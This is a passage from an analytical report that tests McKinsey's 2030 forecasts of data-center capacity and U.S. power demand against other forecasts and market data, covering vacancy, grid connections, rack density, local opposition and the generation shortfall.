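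The global figure of 219 GW included about 90 GW in the United States, leaving about 129 GW for other countries. If McKinsey's view of those countries has not changed, the revised U.S. figure of 121 GW would bring the global total to about 250 GW, between the middle and high scenarios. This is a rough calculation, but McKinsey would have to expect much less demand from the rest of the world to keep 219 GW as its central case.

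### Other American forecasts

Other forecasters have made revisions of a similar size.

| Forecast for the United States in 2030 | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) | 56% |
| BloombergNEF | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | 52% |
| McKinsey | over 80 GW (September 2024) | 121 GW (July 2026) | up to 51% |

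EPRI, an electricity research institute, has also raised its forecast. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will consume 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today, and puts the new range 60 percent above EPRI's earlier scenarios.

BloombergNEF's main reason is that developers keep announcing projects. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that the American pipeline grew by 101 GW in about seven months. Installed capacity in 2025 was also 16 percent above the firm's forecast. EPRI likewise bases its scenarios on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans.

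Announced projects are weaker evidence than completed ones, however. Of the 100 largest American projects, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center, and those 52 account for 87 GW. BloombergNEF says this may not lead to cancellations but does raise the risk of delays and failures.

A second approach, used by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026), is to count the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, estimate each device's average power draw, and add storage, networking and cooling. They estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 521 TWh or as high as 843 TWh if every uncertain assumption errs in the same direction.

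McKinsey's September 2024 forecast had 178 TWh and 606 TWh for the same years. Berkeley's figures are 7 to 8 percent higher for both years, and both forecasts grow by 22 to 23 percent a year. The forecasts are also close for 2028, with McKinsey at 450 TWh and Berkeley at 464 TWh. This agreement supports McKinsey's forecast of American electricity use, but it doesn't cover the global forecast of up to 219 GW.

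The two forecasts aren't fully independent, since both firms use data from IDC. Smith and colleagues also had to make some generous assumptions. They assign all of the world's custom AI chips to the United States because they found no data on where the chips end up, and they do not model shortages of components or grid power. Their result also depends heavily on how intensively servers run. Raising the idle power and utilization of inference servers from 20 to 30 percent increases the 2030 figure to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

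The IEA used broadly the same method in early 2025 and projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments, and those assumptions are unstable. In recent editions, IDC cut the number of AI chips it expects in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue projections, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

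Forecasts based on equipment have changed less than those based on projects. Berkeley's new estimate for 2028 is in the middle of the range it published in 2024, and the IEA's global projection has barely changed. Perhaps the equipment forecasters are slow to see what developers are planning, or developers may be announcing buildings for which nobody has yet ordered the chips. BloombergNEF checked its main forecast against a scenario based on expected sales of AI chips. The scenario's figure for American capacity in 2030 was 42 GW higher, which supports the developers' plans.

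### A count of disclosed AI projects

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) present the strongest contrary evidence in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They looked for AI data centers one by one and found 13.8 GW in 2024, rising to 48.5 GW in 2030 if companies carry out their disclosed plans. McKinsey forecast 156 GW of AI demand in 2030, more than three times as much.

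Xie and colleagues began with an inventory of 9,946 data centers, assembled from company websites, permits, grid records and similar documents. The documents showed AI hardware or infrastructure built for AI at 181 candidate sites. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to identify which physical features, such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling, set those sites apart, and used the resulting rules to find others. They reran the classification 5,000 times with small changes and weighted each borderline site by the share of runs that classified it as AI. They also discounted planned sites to reflect the chance that those sites won't be completed.

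This method leaves a lot out. If a site's documents don't mention AI and its recorded features don't meet the rules, the site stays "unresolved" and adds nothing to the total. Xie and colleagues state that missing evidence does not show that a site has no AI. Their finding of only 2.5 GW in China by 2030 may reflect limited disclosure more than the scale of Chinese AI.

The definitions also differ, because Xie and colleagues count sites, while McKinsey counts AI work wherever it runs. McKinsey reports that about 70 percent of new core cloud campuses combine general computing with inference. The operator of such a campus may never advertise it as an AI facility, so the inventory may miss it. The difference can also raise the count, because the inventory includes the whole capacity of any mixed campus that qualifies, even the part that runs ordinary software.

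Most of the gap in definitions already existed in 2024, when McKinsey's figures imply 31 GW of AI demand, over twice the 13.8 GW in the inventory. Unbuilt projects can't explain the 2024 difference. Either the inventory misses more than half of existing AI capacity, or McKinsey includes a good deal of capacity that is suitable for AI but not used for it. If the same proportion held in 2030, the 48.5 GW would correspond to 109 GW on McKinsey's definition, well short of 156 GW but equal to the AI demand in McKinsey's constrained case.

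Xie and colleagues say that AI-oriented sites make up 29 percent of the data-center capacity they observe for 2030. That implies a total capacity of about 167 GW, close to McKinsey's low scenario of 171 GW, although some of the 167 GW may be facility power rather than IT load. On this evidence, the two sources differ much more on AI's share of global data-center capacity than on the total.

In a separate count, Morales (2026) reports 93 large AI factories with a projected capacity of around 50 GW in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Xie and colleagues reach a similar total, 48.5 GW, from 391 facilities. Their capacity per facility is lower partly because they discount unfinished projects. Morales's count excludes smaller AI data centers, so a full count by the same method would give a higher total.

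Later announcements could raise both counts, but there is limited time to build more data centers by 2030. BloombergNEF finds that hyperscalers take 5.3 years on average to plan and build a data center, and other developers 8.4 years. Most data centers that will open by 2030 should already be in planning, even if some aren't yet public.

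## Whether data centers and power would fall short

McKinsey's October 2024 report predicted a data-center deficit, in which customers want more capacity than the industry can offer. In July 2026, McKinsey also predicted a generation shortfall in the United States, in which electricity demand outgrows the capacity of power plants that can run when needed. Either shortage can occur without the other. For example, a region with plenty of power plants can still have too few finished data centers or too few power lines to connect them.

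### The data-center deficit

In 2024 McKinsey estimated that the United States alone could be more than 15 GW short of data-center capacity by 2030, even if developers finished every known project on time. It said the deficit was hard to estimate, partly because owners disclose little about their long-term plans. McKinsey's forecast for US demand was then just over 80 GW, so known projects would have brought total capacity to roughly 65 GW.

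A list of planned projects made six years ahead leaves out those not yet announced, and developers have since announced many more. By July 2026, McKinsey had raised its forecast, but it found that contracted and high-confidence projects still came to about twice the growth it expected by 2030. A deficit is still possible, but only if developers fail to finish enough of their planned projects.

McKinsey also wrote that avoiding a deficit would require building at least twice the capacity built since 2000, in less than a quarter of the time. Growing from 60 GW to between 171 and 219 GW would add 111 to 159 GW, or 1.9 to 2.7 times the starting level, so the claim holds for the middle scenario and roughly for the low one. Over six years, the additions would average 19 to 27 GW a year, compared with about 2.4 GW a year since 2000. JLL's forecast of 97 GW of new supply between 2025 and 2030 averages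 19 GW a year, the bottom of that range.

Some projects are already running late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data-center projects due in 2026 could face delays. In February, up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. Even so, the industry added a record amount of capacity in 2025.

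### Vacancy and rents

McKinsey based its claim that supply was already tight on the American colocation market. Rents in most major markets fell steadily from 2014 to 2020, then rose an average of 35 percent by 2023. Tenants had already leased the space due to open over the next two to three years. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centers, less than 1 percent of space was vacant in 2024.

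The market has since tightened. *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), by the property-services firm CBRE, puts Northern Virginia's available capacity at 10.8 MW out of 4,497 MW, a vacancy rate of 0.2 percent. CBRE found that across the eight major markets it tracks, supply grew by a third in the year to mid-2026, yet vacancy fell from 1.6 to 1.4 percent. Tenants had already leased 80 percent of the space under construction. The remainder, less than 1,500 MW, would last about six months at the current pace.

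Rents have kept rising, though not always as fast as in 2020–2023, when they rose 35 percent, or about 10.5 percent a year. CBRE reports that rents for small deployments of 250 to 500 kilowatts rose 6.6 percent in 2025, after three years of double-digit increases. In the first half of 2026, rents rose 4.3 to 8.3 percent, depending on deployment size.

JLL's count covers more of the continent than CBRE's. Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reports 1 percent vacancy and 66 GW under construction in North America, with customers committed to 95 percent of it. The 66 GW is almost four fifths of the 84 GW of new IT load that McKinsey expects in the United States by 2030, although the two areas differ slightly. Steele also reports that customers absorbed 25 GW in six months, 17 times CBRE's figure for its eight markets. The 25 GW almost certainly includes contracts for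 unbuilt data centers, since tenants are now signing for space due in 2028.

Low vacancy is good evidence of a tight market but little evidence of how large the deficit is. Buildings leased before completion open full whether unmet demand is 1 GW or 50 GW. The shortage is also less severe outside the United States. World Property Journal's *Global AI Demand Drives Data Center Crunch, Construction Boom* reports that average vacancy across the world's 16 largest markets was 6.7 percent in early 2026, down from 8.3 percent a year earlier.

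### Grid connections and remote sites

McKinsey reported in 2024 that utilities could not build transmission lines fast enough in some established markets. A utility might supply a new 100 MW campus with only 15 to 25 MW at a time. Grid connections remain a bottleneck. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) identifies them, rather than generating capacity, as the main constraint on American data centers.

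McKinsey's starkest example was Dublin, where it said Ireland had stopped issuing new grid connections to data centers until 2028. The halt ended in December 2025. The regulator's criteria since 2021 had been strict enough to work like a ban, though there was never a formal one, as William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* explains. Under the new policy, data centers must install generators or batteries able to meet their full demand and supply power to the grid when needed, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) adds that larger sites must provide new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of their annual demand.

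McKinsey also observed that training an AI model doesn't require quick responses to users, so developers were building training sites in places such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, where power was easier to get. That observation has held up well. Steele reports that newer markets, including West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas, now account for 77 percent of North American capacity under development. The shift may slow as inference overtakes training, because inference benefits from being near customers. CBRE expects demand to move toward sites of 25 to 75 MW closer to cities.

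### On-site power

In 2024 McKinsey reported that a few operators had begun to try on-site generation, using fuel cells, batteries or renewables. On-site generation has since become a common plan, usually fueled by natural gas. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of power-industry leaders, 65 percent expected to deploy some on-site power, and nearly 60 percent expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even once grid power was available.

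Plans are well ahead of construction. Using satellite images, the IEA found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects with on-site gas power. The IEA estimates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, so buyers have to wait for turbines too.

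The IEA expects data centers to use 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that range refers to generating capacity, the load it can reliably serve is only 9 to 21 GW, because some of the generators are spares.

### Rack density and cooling

McKinsey expected average power density to rise from 17 kilowatts per rack in 2024 to as much as 30 by 2027, and denser racks need different cooling.

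| Power per rack | Cooling method in McKinsey's report |
|---|---|
| Up to about 50 kW | Cold air circulates around the servers |
| 40–60 kW | A liquid-cooled heat exchanger on the back of the rack removes heat from the air |
| 60–120 kW | Liquid flows through a cold plate attached to the chips |
| 100 kW, or over 150 kW in some systems | Servers sit in a tank of fluid that does not conduct electricity |

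Surveys from 2026 differ on whether rack densities are rising as fast as McKinsey expected. *The Data Center Density Dilemma* (Kleyman, 2026) reports that AFCOM, an association for data-center professionals, found an average of 27 kilowatts per rack, close to McKinsey's forecast and up from 16 a year earlier. But *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of only 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 without a few very dense facilities. Only 24 percent of operators had any rack of 30 kilowatts or more.

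The surveys probably measure different things. Donnellan and colleagues asked for the most common density at each site, which a few powerful racks barely affect. In a hall with 90 racks at 8 kilowatts and 10 at 120, the most common density is 8 kilowatts but the average is about 19. Their survey also gives a small company data center the same weight as a huge AI campus, so it is a poor guide to where most of the world's capacity is. For AI servers, the IEA finds that power density rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to quadruple by 2027.

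Liquid cooling has spread faster than McKinsey implied by describing it as slow to catch on. Kleyman reports that 36 percent of AFCOM's respondents already use it and another 28 percent plan to within two years. Retrofitting old buildings adds some AI-ready capacity without new grid connections, but CBRE finds that converting an air-cooled site can delay its opening by more than six months. Conversion can also leave floor space unused, because fewer, denser racks use up the building's whole power supply. An IT load of 30 MW fills about 1,760 racks at 17 kilowatts each, but only 250 at 120 kilowatts.

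### Local opposition

McKinsey's 2024 report does not discuss opposition from neighbors, which has since become a serious obstacle in the United States. Counts of affected projects vary because some cover only cancellations and others include delays.

| Period | Projects affected by local opposition | Size | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 canceled | – | Heatmap Pro |
| 2025 | 25 canceled | 4.7 GW | Heatmap Pro |
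| January–March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
| July–September 2026 | 16 canceled | $64 billion | Relae |

Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports the Heatmap Pro figures. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report the Data Center Watch figures. In the latest quarter, local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

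At the IEA's price of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, $64 billion would buy 1.3 to 1.6 GW, or more if the $64 billion excludes the computers. McKinsey counts 4 GW of projects postponed by community action in the first quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would postpone 16 GW, almost as much as McKinsey expects American IT load to grow in a year. However, developers have far more projects than they need, and many can move to another site. So far, opposition seems to have delayed and moved projects more than it has reduced total construction.

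### The generation shortfall

McKinsey's July 2026 estimate compares the firm power available in the United States by 2030 with the expected growth in demand.

| Item | GW |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity at existing plants that can run when needed | +40 |
| New capacity that companies have committed to build | +100 |
| Coal and older gas plants expected to retire | −50 to −75 |
| Growth in demand | −120 |
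| Result | −30 to −55 |

Whether power falls short depends largely on how many old plants retire. If they all kept running, the country would have 20 GW to spare. To close the gap, owners would have to keep open 30 of the 50 GW expected to retire in the better case, or 55 of the 75 GW in the worse one. Utilities are already extending the lives of some plants, but McKinsey considers this insufficient.

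Only months earlier, McKinsey had been less sure of a gap. In its early 2026 slides, it estimated that the country would need 90 to 100 GW of firm capacity for new data centers and could supply 60 to 105 GW. Those ranges allowed for anything from a 40 GW shortfall to a 15 GW surplus. If demand is 120 GW instead, the same supply leaves a shortfall of 15 to 60 GW. The higher demand forecast is enough to make a gap expected rather than just possible, so the expected shortfall depends on that forecast being right.

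The sum could also understate the gap. McKinsey gives 120 GW both as the growth in data centers' power demand and as the growth in demand used in the sum. If the sum leaves out factories, homes and vehicles, the true gap is larger. A national total also hides regional shortages, since spare power in one state is of little use in another without transmission lines. McKinsey says parts of the Mid-Atlantic, Gulf and Midwest have almost no spare capacity.

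Canceled power projects may have less effect than their size suggests. Bisnow's *Nearly 2,000 U.S. Power Projects Nixed This Year* (2025) reports that developers dropped 266 GW of planned generation in 2025, about a quarter of the country's existing capacity. Only 5 GW of that was gas. Most was solar, wind and batteries, which provide less firm power per gigawatt than gas does, although batteries can help during short peaks.

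### Whether the shortage is overstated

Skeptics can point to the applications that data-center developers file with utilities. McKinsey finds that requests to connect large users are nine times the growth it expects by 2030. If that growth is its 120 GW of new power demand, the requests total about 1,080 GW, roughly the capacity of all existing American power plants. Developers file several requests for one project to see which utility can supply power first, and some hope to sell their place in the queue.

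Demand for power in Ohio shrank when applicants had to commit money. Fifty customers had expressed interest in 30 GW from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. A new tariff then required large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers paid for studies of 13 GW and signed contracts for only 5.6 GW, 81 percent less than the original 30 GW.

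Even the cautious forecast from the utility AEP was too high. In September 2025, AEP counted only projects that had paid for a study, reduced their total by 15 percent and expected 11.1 GW of load (AEP, 2025), but developers signed for about half of that.

But the 81 percent fall was in interest, while contracted load was growing. AEP Ohio had signed 12.2 GW of data-center contracts before the tariff, according to The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren't buying it*. The new contracts raised the total by almost half, to nearly 18 GW by 2035. Contracts at the utility's parent company, which operates in several states, doubled to 56 GW in about four months, mostly because of Texas (T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026)).

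McKinsey also didn't use the inflated requests to calculate its shortfall. It started from 120 GW of demand growth, about a ninth of the queue, so removing every speculative request would leave the shortfall unchanged. The queue is therefore weak evidence against McKinsey's forecast, though it is good evidence against forecasts that count requests.

A better objection is that data centers could use less power during the grid's busiest hours. A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in those hours, so data centers that cut back then could connect without new plants. McKinsey finds that operators have shown little willingness to do this, partly because AI computing is worth far more to them than the power costs. The cuts would also have to be large. McKinsey's forecast of 121 GW of American IT load in 2030 corresponds to about 173 GW of total power demand, so closing a gap of 30 to 55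 GW would mean cutting data centers' combined use by 17 to 32 percent at the peak.

Batteries could meet part of a data center's demand when the grid is strained, without interrupting the computers. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030 and suggests faster grid connections for operators who agree to be flexible in their grid use. McKinsey concedes that companies may accept a less reliable supply if it lets them open sooner. Regulators can also make such flexibility a condition of connection, as Ireland's new rules do.

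### Power, chips or money

Gartner says power now constrains AI capacity, and CBRE names power, infrastructure and local approvals as the main limits on new supply. American data centers still grew in 2025, receiving more grid power than 451 Research had forecast, according to S&P Global (2026). Donnellan and colleagues find that most existing operators have enough power for their near-term plans, so the shortage mainly affects developers of new sites.

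Chips are probably the tighter limit on worldwide growth through 2027, because of the memory shortage the IEA describes. Within the United States, low vacancy suggests that power and construction are the tighter limit, since more finished buildings would likely be unleased if chips were the only bottleneck. This evidence is imperfect, because a tenant may lease a hall and wait months for servers.

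Financing has been available so far. Steele reports $250 billion of AI-related bond sales in the first half of 2026, and JLL expects construction to generate over $700 billion of long-term debt within 30 months. But if investors lost confidence in AI's returns, financing could quickly become the main limit, even in places with power and chips.

McKinsey forecast demand for data-center capacity, which a power shortage would not directly reduce, though it would limit construction. If customers wanted 219 GW in 2030 and developers could power only 180 GW, McKinsey's middle scenario would be correct and there would be a 39 GW shortfall. The forecast is therefore hard to disprove by adding up the capacity built. Unmet demand should show up in rents, vacancy rates and advance leasing, but these don't measure how many gigawatts customers want.

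A lasting shortage would also reduce demand below McKinsey's projection, because higher rents and long waits would lead some customers to use smaller models, run their computers harder or abandon projects.
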